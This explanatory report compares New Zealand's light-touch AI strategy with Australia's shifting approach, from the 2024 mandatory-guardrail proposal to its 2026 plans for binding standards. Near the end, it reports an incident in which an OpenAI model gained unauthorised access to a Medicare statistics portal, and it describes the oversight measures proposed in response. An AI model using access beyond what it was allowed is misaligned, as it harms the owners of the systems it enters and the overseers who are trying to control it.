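# New Zealand's and Australia's AI policies compared, 2024 to 2026

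## New Zealand's 2025 AI strategy and the laws it relies on

New Zealand published its first national artificial intelligence (AI) strategy in July 2025. The strategy aims to get businesses to use AI and relies on laws that predate the technology to regulate it. Australia proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024 but dropped them in December 2025. In 2026 it turned to binding rules for large data centres and for the few companies that build the most capable AI models, but these are still proposals.

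*New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE). In its foreword, Shane Reti, the science, innovation and technology minister at the time, acknowledged that New Zealand had been the only country in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, without a published AI strategy. This had hurt the country's standing. In a June 2025 Cabinet paper, MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025), Reti told colleagues that New Zealand ranked 40th of 188 countries on one index of AI readiness and 35th of 36 on another, and that many such indices include whether a country has a strategy. Part of the purpose was therefore to have a published strategy, and Reti was fairly open about this. He called the accompanying guidance for businesses "as practically important as the strategy is symbolically important".

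### The 2024 position

The policy is a year older than the strategy. In June 2024 Judith Collins, then the minister responsible for science and technology, took MBIE's *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to Cabinet. Cabinet agreed to her proposal that the government should work through existing laws rather than a standalone AI Act, and consider new regulation only "to unlock innovation or address acute risks".

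Collins argued that New Zealand's privacy, consumer and human rights laws already cover AI because they mostly set out principles and do not single out particular technologies. Collins also argued that AI has so many uses that a law built around "predicted uses" or "speculated harms" would cover too much and hold back productivity. If the existing laws proved insufficient, Collins wanted ministers to consider voluntary guidance, industry codes, technical standards and audit requirements.

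The test is looser than it appears, because Collins never defined an acute risk. Elsewhere in the same paper, Collins wrote that the government could update existing laws to address "AI harms", which is a lower bar. The paper also cites a 2023 survey in which two-thirds of New Zealanders were very or extremely concerned that AI might be used maliciously, go unregulated and cause unintended harm, and another in which 78% of small businesses worried that AI was outpacing regulation. Collins treated this mistrust mainly as an obstacle to uptake that clear government support and a promise of restraint would help remove, but the same figures could also be read as evidence that people want more regulation.

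### What the strategy contains

MBIE published the strategy on 8 July 2025. It starts from the problem of low uptake. 67% of larger New Zealand businesses used some form of AI in 2024, but 68% of small and medium ones had no plans to evaluate or invest in it, a much higher share than MBIE reports for Australia. The strategy centres on four barriers to adoption and sets out a government action to address each.

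| Barrier | MBIE's account of the problem | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory uncertainty | Some businesses are unsure how current law applies to AI and what new duties may follow | A commitment to stable, light-touch policy under existing law |
| Perceived complexity, ethics and risk | Businesses worry about privacy, security and bias, and feel they lack the expertise | Voluntary Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses |
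| Lack of understanding and perceived value | 97% of workers had heard of AI, but only 34% could clearly explain it | Publication of the strategy itself |
| Lack of AI skills | 43% of non-users gave lack of expertise as their main reason | University courses, tertiary education funding, mentoring for small businesses |

Little in the right-hand column is new spending. Reti told Cabinet that the strategy had no immediate financial implications because agencies would pay for the work from existing budgets or separate appropriations. The sums MBIE lists under skills, such as $213 million for tuition and training subsidies (all amounts are in New Zealand dollars), support tertiary education generally and would have been spent without an AI strategy.

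An earlier draft of MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made public through an official information request, was more specific than the published version. It included a timetable of actions by agency, among them a possible review of copyright policy for AI from 2027, and a commitment to refresh the actions in 2026. It also had four indicators of success: research spending on AI, business use of AI, enrolment in relevant courses, and New Zealand's place in an international readiness index. The published version omits both the timetable and the indicators, so anyone assessing whether the strategy has worked has to choose their own measures.

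The main strategic choice is to apply AI and let others build foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT). MBIE argues that these models often cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, that they need data mostly controlled by large technology companies, and that economies of scale favour bigger countries. It thinks New Zealand does better by adapting other people's models to farming, healthcare and similar local strengths. MBIE does not rule out local development, and cites examples such as the media organisation Te Hiku Media, which built a speech recognition model that transcribes te reo Māori, the Māori language, with 92% accuracy. The economic argument seems sound for a country of New Zealand's size. But the choice means that New Zealand has little direct say over how the most widely used models are made, and that its law mostly applies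 to AI when a local firm or agency uses it.

The headline estimate is that generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, could add $76 billion to the economy by 2038, more than 15% of gross domestic product. MBIE credits the figure to Microsoft. Reti's Cabinet paper credits it to Microsoft and the consultancy Accenture, puts it at "up to $75 billion", and adds that the technology could free up 275 hours per worker each year. The estimate describes what could happen if the technology is adopted, and Microsoft sells generative AI, so it is better read as an upper bound from an interested party than as a forecast.

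The government relies on the OECD AI Principles, which 42 countries have agreed to, for its ethical framework. Five of the principles concern values: inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and democratic values, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. Five more are recommendations to governments on matters such as research, skills and international cooperation. Collins's 2024 paper describes the principles as soft law, meaning that nobody enforces them but adherents are strongly expected to implement them. MBIE holds that adopting them requires no regulation beyond existing law, so a New Zealander who wants transparency or accountability from a company that uses AI has to find a statute that provides it.

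The guidance for businesses makes the principles more practical. MBIE's *About this guidance* describes it as a voluntary resource for organisations of every size, including sole traders and non-profits. Under the guidance, a business first works out why it wants AI, then checks its ordinary foundations, such as privacy, cybersecurity and procurement, and finally manages the risks of the particular system over its life. Businesses decide how far each part applies. The advice is sensible and may well be useful to a small firm with no legal department. Ignoring it is not itself unlawful, but firms must still follow the laws behind it.

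### How existing law regulates AI

Those laws prohibit kinds of conduct, whatever tools a business uses. MBIE's *Governance and accountability* includes a table of relevant statutes for businesses, from directors' duties under the Companies Act to copyright and broadcasting law. Four of the statutes matter most for the public.

**The Privacy Act 2020** governs personal information through its information privacy principles. The Act does not mention AI, but *AI and Privacy in New Zealand* (Massey, Pool and Hemingway, 2026), a guide from the law firm Bell Gully, shows how the principles apply at each stage of an AI system's life. A company that wants to train a model on customer records must need those records for a lawful purpose, so it is risky to stockpile data in case it proves useful later. The company must take reasonable steps to tell people why it is collecting their information, and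 a new principle extends similar duties to information from third parties. Before acting on a model's inference about someone, the company must take reasonable steps to check that the inference is accurate and not misleading. Systems that process biometric information, such as facial recognition, also fall under a 2025 code that requires an assessment of whether the use is proportionate.

Complaints under the Privacy Act go to the Privacy Commissioner and can proceed to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, according to *Automation under review*, a commentary by the law firm Simpson Grierson. The Act does not cover AI that uses no personal information. It does not require privacy impact assessments, which would reveal problems before a system goes live. It also has no equivalent of the Australian rule, effective from 10 December 2026, that requires organisations to disclose certain automated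 decisions that significantly affect people.

**The Fair Trading Act 1986** prohibits misleading and deceptive conduct in trade, and the Commerce Commission, the competition and consumer regulator, enforces it. On 18 November 2026 the Commission issued guidance on how this Act and the Commerce Act apply to AI. According to Xinhua's *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026), the Commission's deputy chair, Anne Callinan, said businesses remain accountable whether people, algorithms or AI systems make the decisions.

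The guidance creates no new law but shows how existing law applies to AI. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) gives the example of a shop that can be liable because its chatbot promises customers a refund policy the shop does not have. A business needs reasonable grounds for any claim about its products, and an AI tool's output is not necessarily evidence that the claim is true. The Commission also warns against AI-generated reviews that reflect no real customer's experience, and against "AI washing", where a seller overstates how much AI a product uses. The maximum penalty is $600,000 for a business and $200,000 for an individual, but each breach can attract its own penalty, so the total can be higher. In August 2026, for example, the District Court ordered the company behind The TV Shop to pay $1,104,000 for conduct that included staff posting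 positive reviews without disclosing their connection to the business. The case did not involve AI, but the same prohibition would cover AI-generated reviews.

**The Commerce Act 1986**, which the Commission also enforces, deals with harm to competition. MBIE's guidance gives a hypothetical example in which three makers of smart thermostats each decide to buy the same AI pricing tool, which pools their confidential pricing data and recommends prices to all of them. Their prices rise together and stay high even when demand is low. The companies risk breaching section 30 of the Act, which prohibits cartels, even though they have never spoken to one another. According to News Wire, the possible penalties are up to seven years in prison for individuals and, for companies, the greatest of $10 million, three times the commercial gain or 10% of turnover. Neither of the Commission's two Acts is much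 help to job applicants unfairly screened out by a recruitment tool, because the tool doesn't restrict competition or mislead customers.

The Human Rights Act 1993 prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex and race in employment, housing, the supply of goods and services, and certain other areas. A person who believes that an AI system has discriminated against them can complain to the Human Rights Commission, which offers mediation, and can then take the case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. A job applicant, for example, would have to suspect that software played a part and that it treated them worse than others, but the employer has no general duty to tell them that it used any. The Act also does not cover arbitrary or wrong decisions by an AI system unless they discriminate on a prohibited ground.

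All four statutes depend largely on someone noticing a problem after it has happened. The Commerce Commission makes this point about its own two Acts in its *Q and As AI webinar*, contrasting them with modern AI laws overseas, which tend to designate certain activities and set rules in advance to prevent harm from them. A remedy after the fact is often good enough for a misleading refund policy, since the customer knows what went wrong and the loss is small. It is weaker where the harm is severe, hard to reverse or invisible to the person who suffers it.

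New Zealand has no overarching law, standards or guidance on how government agencies should use automated decision-making lawfully and consistently, according to the Law Commission (2026), an independent body that advises on law reform. In April 2026 it announced a review that will consider whether agencies need specific authority from Parliament before they automate decisions, and what safeguards should apply. The Commission plans to consult the public in 2027 and report by mid-2028. The review does not cover general regulation of AI.

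### The criticism and the government's answer

The Cabinet paper that approved the strategy includes a criticism of it, added at the Privacy Commissioner's request. The Commissioner said the government had covered the potential benefits of AI well but had missed the chance to fully consider the risks, and cited a survey of 47 countries in which New Zealanders were the least likely to show high acceptance of AI and four out of five did not think current regulation adequate. The Commissioner did not want an AI Act at this stage, but objected that nobody had analysed where existing law works and where it falls short, although some gaps were already known. The Commissioner suggested updating the Privacy Act as a first step. A year earlier, the same office had asked Collins for quick progress on how existing law applies to AI. The Commerce Commission issued guidance on its own two Acts more than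 two years after that request.

Andrew Lensen, an AI researcher at Victoria University of Wellington who had earlier criticised Collins's position in a NZ Herald column, argued in July 2025 that the strategy contained much about economic opportunity and too little about ethical and social risk. More than twenty experts called for AI regulation in an open letter the same year. Reti reported to Cabinet that the universities, research institutes and industry groups that saw a draft before publication broadly agreed that a strategy was needed, but that many wanted more direct intervention, including investment in national capabilities and infrastructure.

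The strategy also leaves out the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs from which many of the government's obligations to Māori derive. Collins accepted in her 2024 paper that the Crown might have Treaty obligations arising from the development and use of AI. Neither Reti's Cabinet paper nor the published strategy includes an equivalent statement. MBIE does include a case study on Māori cultural knowledge, in which it recognises the risk that developers will train models on this knowledge without consent. It also notes that Te Puni Kōkiri, the Māori development ministry, is exploring ways to prevent commercial misappropriation. The case study covers some of the practical concerns but does not acknowledge that the Crown may have obligations to Māori in this area. The Law Commission's review will consider that question only for automated decisions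 by government.

The government's answer, as Reti put it to Cabinet, is that ministers can still update existing laws under a light-touch approach when the evidence supports it, whether to support innovation or to "provide guardrails", and that businesses need stable settings in the meantime if they are to invest. Reti also proposed that New Zealand's rules should be no more restrictive than those of comparable OECD countries. This is a reasonable reply to people who want a comprehensive AI Act now, particularly when few countries have much experience of running one. It is a weaker reply to the Privacy Commissioner's objection. Updating laws on the basis of evidence requires some part of government to look for that evidence, and the strategy gives no agency the task of reviewing the statutes for gaps.

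### Labour's pledge and the 2026 election

The Labour Party, the main opposition, offered an alternative during the 2026 election campaign. On 9 September its leader, Chris Hipkins, and its technology spokesperson, Reuben Davidson, promised an Office of AI within the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026). The office would coordinate AI policy across government, develop standards and plan for the effects on the workforce. A senior minister would be responsible for AI. Labour also promised to identify gaps in the law, strengthen protections where needed and ban non-consensual deepfake pornography. It would develop a framework for creators to control and be paid for AI's use of their work, and require data centres to secure their own renewable energy. It would also work with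 iwi and hapū (Māori tribes and subtribes) on the governance of Māori data, and with Australia to align standards.

The pledge addresses several complaints about the 2025 strategy, most importantly that nobody was in charge of finding gaps, but it is still some way short of an AI Act. The office would run on existing resources, Davidson could not say what the whole policy would cost, and the independent regulator Labour had in mind was for online safety. National, the centre-right party that led the government behind the 2025 strategy, had already proposed an online safety regulator as part of its plan for a social media ban. Labour would give that body a wider role, including advice on AI.

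No bloc won a majority in New Zealand's election on 7 November 2026. In the final count, National and its partners, ACT and New Zealand First, won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, and the centrist Opportunity Party won seven, according to Inquisitr's *New Zealand PM Luxon's coalition falls a seat short of majority* (2026). Prime Minister Christopher Luxon, of National, had repeatedly ruled out working with Opportunity during the campaign. After the final results, he announced formal negotiations with the party and warned that they could take time, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026).

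Labour appears to have even less chance of putting its AI policy into effect. The remaining parties hold 58 seats, so even with Opportunity's seven they would reach only 65. A Labour-led majority would need one of the present governing parties to change sides, or another election, which Opportunity's leader, Qiulae Wong, has not ruled out. Opportunity could also seek changes to AI policy in an agreement with National, though ACT and New Zealand First would have to accept them. By early December the parties had not reached an agreement, and Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a government unlikely before the new year. Until one is formed, Luxon's ministers remain in office as caretakers and the 2025 strategy remains New Zealand's AI policy.

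## Australia's proposed mandatory guardrails and why they were dropped

Three months after New Zealand's Cabinet agreed to regulate AI through existing laws, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources concluded that existing laws were not enough. Its *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) proposed ten mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI, but the guardrails never became law.

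Like New Zealand, Australia already had privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination laws that apply to AI, but the department thought they had several weaknesses. Many put duties on the business that uses an AI system but not on the company that built it, and many assume that a human makes the decisions. People harmed by an opaque system may struggle to prove what went wrong, and the law often helps them only after the harm has occurred. The department wanted duties that apply before a product reaches the market, as Australia has for medicines. It also argued that low public trust was slowing adoption and that regulation would help. Judith Collins had looked at similar evidence of mistrust in New Zealand but promised restraint.

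### What counted as high-risk

For AI with a known or foreseeable use, the department proposed that organisations consider the risk of harm to:

- a person's rights under Australian human rights law and the country's international obligations
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position or reputation, or something similarly significant
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
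- the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law.

They would then weigh how severe, widespread and likely the harm could be, and whether anything had been done to reduce it. Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would be high-risk, while software that fills in payroll forms from timesheets probably would not. Using facial recognition to unlock a phone is not necessarily high-risk, but a shop's use of it against theft might be, depending on what the shop does with the results.

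The European Union's AI Act and Canada's draft law both list high-risk uses. The department preferred principles because a list can cover harmless uses and miss new ones. But under principles, each organisation has to classify its own systems. A small firm can check a list, but would find it much harder to judge whether its software threatens the rule of law. The department recognised this problem and asked whether a list would be clearer.

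The department treated general-purpose models separately because people can use or adapt them for many purposes, so nobody can foresee every risk. It said it was concerned about "advanced, highly-capable" models, but proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models, with no minimum level of capability. On its face, this would cover a small free model as well as the most powerful ones. The EU, by contrast, places some duties on all such models and further duties on those that pose a "systemic risk". The department asked whether Australia should also set a threshold, perhaps based on the amount of computation used to train a model.

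### The ten guardrails

The department defined developers as those who design, build, train, adapt or combine AI models and applications, and deployers as those who supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. One organisation can be both. The department divided the duties between the two roles, aiming to place each duty on whoever could best control the risk.

| Guardrails | Developers | Deployers |
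|---|---|---|
| Governance and risk management (1 and 2) | Publish their governance arrangements; manage risks in the model and its foreseeable uses | Publish who oversees the system; manage the risks of their particular use |
| Data and testing (3 and 4) | Check and record the sources of training data; test the model before release and keep improving it | Check and protect any data they add; monitor the system in use |
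| Human oversight (5) | Design the system so that people can understand it and intervene | Train the people who oversee it |
| Disclosure and contestability (6, 7 and 8) | Make it possible to label AI-generated content; explain the system's abilities and limits to deployers | Tell people when AI makes decisions about them or is talking to them; handle complaints; report incidents to developers |
| Records and conformity assessment (9 and 10) | Keep technical records; show that the system complies before anyone deploys it | Keep records of use; possibly reassess the system after retraining or changing it |

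If a shop's facial recognition system had counted as high-risk, its developer would have had to test how accurately it recognised people from different social groups, record where the training photographs came from, and complete a conformity assessment before the shop could use it. The shop would have had to train the staff in charge of the system, tell people when it was used to make decisions about them, give anyone wrongly identified a way to complain, and report serious failures to the developer. Much of this would have happened before anyone was harmed, which is the main difference from the New Zealand laws described above.

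Some of the proposed duties were fairly loose. Human oversight meant that a person had to be able to review the system's work and reverse a decision if necessary, but nobody had to watch every decision as it was made. Organisations had to make "best efforts" to ensure that people could detect AI-generated content, since watermarking and similar methods were still immature. Other duties were quite demanding. Developers of general-purpose models would have had to test them for dangerous capabilities, and anyone training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have had to tell the government.

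The department had not decided how much a business could adapt someone else's model before it took on the heavier duties of a developer. It had also not decided whether developers, third parties or government bodies would carry out conformity assessments, a choice that depended partly on whether enough qualified assessors existed. Assessment by the developer is a much weaker safeguard than assessment by an independent inspector, so the strength of the scheme was still uncertain.

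### Three ways to make them law

The simplest legal route was to **amend existing laws sector by sector**. Businesses and regulators already knew these laws, firms that work in a single sector would face little duplication, and the government could learn as it went. But agencies might interpret the guardrails differently or decide that other work was more urgent. They could also impose duties before an AI system's release only where their laws already allowed it.

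A **framework law** would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once for the whole economy. Its provisions would take effect only when Parliament amended other laws to refer to them, and existing regulators would enforce them with their existing penalties. This would make the definitions consistent, but the framework would have the same gaps as the laws it relied on, including their limited reach over developers.

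A single **AI Act** would impose the duties directly, and an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce them. The Act would cover developers, apply the same rules across the economy and fit more easily with the EU's approach. The risks were duplication, poor coordination between regulators, and the time and money needed to set up enforcement. The department suggested reducing overlap by exempting areas that existing law covered well, as Canada's draft law did for medical devices.

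The department did not recommend an option, but its analysis supports an Act. One of its main concerns was that existing law rarely applies to the companies that build AI, and only the Act would have fixed that across the economy.

The consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). Some early reactions were favourable, including some from industry. The Law Council of Australia, the national lawyers' body, called the consultation paper "thoughtfully prepared" in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024). The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA, 2024), which had taken part in the government's expert group, urged ministers to adopt the guardrails quickly and aim to have them in place before the next election.

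### The voluntary standard and its successor

The government wanted businesses to start on a voluntary version while it consulted on the mandatory rules. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) came out on 5 September, the day the consultation opened. Like the mandatory proposal, it has ten guardrails, and the first nine are almost identical. The tenth calls for organisations to consult the people their AI affects, whereas the tenth mandatory guardrail would have required a conformity assessment.

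The standard created no new legal duties. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*, following the standard would make it easier to comply with any future regulation, and some of the paperwork might later be needed for mandatory assessments. A business that adopted the standard early was therefore partly preparing for a law that was never passed.

On 21 October 2025 the government replaced the standard with the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), which condenses the ten guardrails into six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The guidance is shorter and easier to follow, with a basic version for organisations new to AI and a more detailed one for the rest. It is written for developers as well as deployers.

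The National AI Centre has kept much of the old standard's substance. It still asks organisations to tell people when AI affects them, provide a way to challenge decisions, and make sure that a person can override the system. But under the old standard, organisations would keep records so that third parties could check compliance. In the basic version of the new guidance, they keep records so that they can audit and review their own governance. The change makes sense for voluntary advice, but it puts less emphasis on outside scrutiny.

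In *Australia launches new AI guidance*, the law firm White & Case called the replacement of the standard after only about a year "somewhat surprising" and said it raised questions about the future of the mandatory guardrails.

### The Productivity Commission's advice

In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the Australian government on economic and social policy, published an interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). It recommended that the government pause work on the guardrails until the government had finished reviewing existing laws for gaps. At the time, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*, the government was preparing to regulate AI, possibly through a dedicated Act and bans on the riskiest uses.

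The Productivity Commission supported AI-specific rules only if existing laws could not be adapted well enough and a rule covering all technologies was not feasible. It feared that poorly designed regulation would discourage companies from developing and using AI. Commissioner Stephen King warned that economy-wide rules aimed at AI could leave Australia "behind the curve", according to the Commission.

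The Commission estimated that AI would add A$116 billion to the economy over the next decade, a figure that drew attention. It based this on a judgement that AI will probably raise multifactor productivity, or output for a given amount of labour and capital, by more than 2.3% in that time. The Commission admitted that this was very uncertain, as estimates in the early studies it examined ranged from 0.5% to 13%.

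The estimate is also a poor guide to whether the guardrails were a good idea, because it measures the benefit of AI and not the cost of regulating it. The industry department's 2024 paper proposed the guardrails even though it cited a similar figure, a Microsoft and Tech Council of Australia estimate that generative AI could contribute A$45 billion to A$115 billion. The two bodies agreed that AI could be worth a great deal but disagreed about whether regulation would slow adoption or make people confident enough to use the technology.

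The Commission's final report did offer some evidence on costs. According to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into harnessing data and digital technologies*, it cited studies that found the EU's data protection law had been costly to implement and had reduced innovation. The warning is reasonable, but the EU law governs personal data across the economy, while the guardrails would have covered only high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The comparison is strongest for general-purpose models, where the proposal was broadest.

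Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) objected to the Commission's advice. *Australia can adopt a third way on artificial intelligence* (UTS, 2025) argued that the promised gains would mean losing important protections, and noted that other economists, including the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, expect much smaller benefits. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025) told the Commission that Australia needed to regulate proactively to ensure that individuals shared in the gains and to address the harms.

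### The National AI Plan

The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan aims to capture the opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. In its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources makes existing law the foundation of regulation and does not mention the mandatory guardrails.

The government's stated reasons are that Australia's laws are strong and mostly apply whatever the technology, that existing regulators know their own sectors best, and that targeted changes allow a faster response to new risks. It therefore plans to address AI harms one by one. It has criminalised non-consensual deepfake material and is considering further restrictions on "nudify" apps, which generate fake nude images of people. It has ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining and is working on changes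 to privacy law. A Treasury review found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for other goods and services, with only minor points to clarify.

Others have had to infer why the government changed its mind. The Productivity Commission's advice is the obvious explanation, since the plan came four months later and follows the same approach, but the plan's safety chapter does not cite it. The government also went further than the Commission's interim report, which had recommended a pause until the reviews of existing law were complete. When the plan came out, the government was still reviewing healthcare regulation and consulting on copyright. The Commission nevertheless supported the decision in its final report, which it sent to the Treasurer eight days after the plan.

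The department's 2024 argument is still the best case for keeping the guardrails. The department warned that dealing with harms sector by sector was already causing "fragmentation, gaps and inconsistency". It also reported that those it had consulted overwhelmingly thought voluntary ethics principles were no longer enough for high-risk uses. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor on the government's expert group, welcomed the proposal because she thought Australia needed to use AI responsibly to get the most from it, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024).

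The plan only partly answers this case. Addressing each harm separately works well for harms such as deepfake pornography, where the conduct is easy to identify and prohibit, but less well when an unreliable system makes decisions in many sectors and the people affected do not know why they were turned down. The Treasury finding does not settle the matter either, because the same legal protection can help people less when a fault is harder to detect or prove.

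Australia has a process for finding regulatory gaps, which New Zealand's strategy lacks. Regulators are to report gaps to a new AI Safety Institute, and the government promised to intervene if more regulation proved necessary. Within eight months, the government was again designing binding rules, though of a different kind.

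## Australia's AI Safety Institute and its 2026 plans for binding rules

The Australian government announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, a week before it published the National AI Plan and dropped the mandatory guardrails. The institute has A$29.9 million in funding and is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It tests AI systems and advises the government. It is not a regulator, but within a year the government had decided it also wanted one.

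### The AI Safety Institute

According to the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the institute assesses what new AI systems can do, publishes research, works with regulators and advises where laws might need updating. It also works with similar bodies abroad through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The ministers gave the institute no power to demand access to a model, delay a release or fine a company, although they promised it the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". If the institute found that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, for example, it could warn the relevant regulator and suggest a change in the law. The regulator could act only if an existing law covered the problem.

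The institute started slowly. It was still recruiting staff in March 2026, and its general manager was a recent appointment in late July, according to IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*. By then it had begun safety tests on frontier AI systems (the most capable models), according to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. It had also set up research partnerships with CSIRO, the national science agency, including on alignment (how to make AI systems act as people intend), and finished a project with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, on the risks that arise when several AI systems interact. Ministers did not name the systems tested or give any results, so it is hard to tell how useful the tests have been.

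In *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*, the legal academics Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) mostly criticised the plan behind the institute, because they wrote in March, before the institute had done much. They asked how the promised monitoring of AI would happen, since agencies would need money, commitment and much better coordination. Courts have had almost no test cases on AI in areas such as negligence, discrimination and consumer law, and it is still very hard to decide who is legally responsible when an AI system causes harm.

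Testing models will not solve that last problem, because a general finding that a model is unreliable does not prove that it caused a lender's software to wrongly reject a particular person. Published test results might still help by showing that the lender should have known about the fault.

Bello y Villarino and Fraser also thought Australian policy was too unpredictable. They noted that the government's retreat from the guardrails had coincided with the start of Donald Trump's presidency, and asked whether another change in Washington would lead Australia to change its policy again. Australia's policy changed again four months later, while Trump was still in office.

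### The Office of AI and the July standards

On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a set of legally binding Australian standards for AI. He also set up an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) to coordinate the design of the standards and bring together other ministers' work on AI. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called the change "significant".

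In his speech *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) acknowledged that the government had so far responded to AI "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". The National AI Plan had presented much the same approach as a strength seven months earlier. Albanese now wanted a single national framework, but he did not want to legislate for every possible risk, because he thought doing so could cost Australia investment.

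He wanted to act quickly mainly because Australia has the land and energy that AI companies need, so the government can set terms before they build. Once they have built what they want, it will be too late to reopen negotiations. This argument works well for data centres, because nobody can build one in Australia without planning approval and a grid connection. It is much weaker for a model that a company trains abroad and offers to Australians over the internet.

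The July plans were mostly about data centres and copyright. Albanese said no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news unless the creator controls the use and the price. Researchers writing for ADM+S called the standards and the new office a good starting point, but wanted much more work on other risks, such as deepfakes and unsafe health apps.

### Consumer safety and automated decisions

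On 20 July ministers listed five priorities for consumer safety. The most ambitious is a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies design their products for safety. According to Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities*, the duty would require companies to assess and reduce risks before harm occurs, whereas the existing Online Safety Act relies on users' complaints.

The other four priorities are:

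- further reform of privacy law
- AI safety in the workplace
- consumer law, including "surveillance pricing", where a shop uses data about customers to set the prices they see, and AI agents that buy things on a person's behalf
- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies, which the government promised after the royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts.

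These measures could directly affect more people than the data centre rules, but some are much further along than others. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* sought comments on a draft privacy bill until 18 September, and the government has also released a draft bill for the digital duty of care. Ministers promised only to examine the options for consumer law. The *IDM* article welcomed the renewed interest in AI governance but questioned whether the plan was coherent. That doubt seems fair, since four ministers lead the five streams of work, and Albanese had called for better coordination only five days earlier.

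One privacy rule is already law under the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*). From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies if they have arranged for a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. The privacy regulator reads this broadly (Neely, 2026, *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*), so an organisation can't avoid the duty by having a person review the program's output.

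An employer that uses software to rank job applicants, for example, will probably have to disclose this in its privacy policy. That is more than New Zealand's law requires, but less than the 2024 guardrails would have required, because the new rule doesn't make the employer tell applicants directly or give them a way to complain. A rejected applicant has to find the policy and work out whether it applies to them. But the rule covers any computer program, so it applies whether or not the software counts as AI.

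### Large data centres and AI training

The first detailed proposals for the standards came in September, in PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper. They would cover data centres of 30 megawatts (MW) or more, according to Neely. Albanese's speech and the Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests*, both from July, describe the main energy and water duties. Companies behind large new data centres would have to:

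- underwrite new power supply
- pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid
- put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out
- reduce their power use when the grid needs it
- minimise their water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure.

A 30 MW data centre running at full power all year would use about 263 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and its owner would have to supply at least that much to the grid. The cost would depend heavily on whether supply and use had to balance over a year or hour by hour, because a solar farm could generate enough over a year but would produce nothing at night. Albanese therefore also wants companies to build "firming", meaning batteries or other backup to keep the supply steady.

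PM&C also proposes that large data centres consult local communities, contribute to training and impose no net costs on consumers. States and territories would keep their planning and approval processes. But the department wants to attract investment as much as control it. It argues that Australia must not turn data centres away, and that national rules would make approvals faster and more certain. Developers would take on the extra costs in return for a clearer route to approval, and the government hopes that people will then accept more data centres.

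Companies that train AI models in Australia would face further conditions. PM&C wants them to invest in local skills and research and to support the creative industries. Companies training frontier models would also have to meet safety conditions, including incident reporting.

### The Medicare incident and the November announcement

In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government by email on 10 September, according to White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*. Albanese later called the direct effects minor and said there was no sign that the model had obtained personal details, but the government had gone almost three months without knowing about the incident.

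The government commissioned a rapid review in September to assess whether existing laws, penalties and reporting arrangements were adequate for cyber incidents involving AI, according to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*. A bipartisan parliamentary committee on AI gave Albanese early advice in October, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee and said the company would support mandatory incident reporting.

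On 10 November Albanese announced that the standards would also include safety and security duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia, wherever they train their models. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
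- notify the Australian government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

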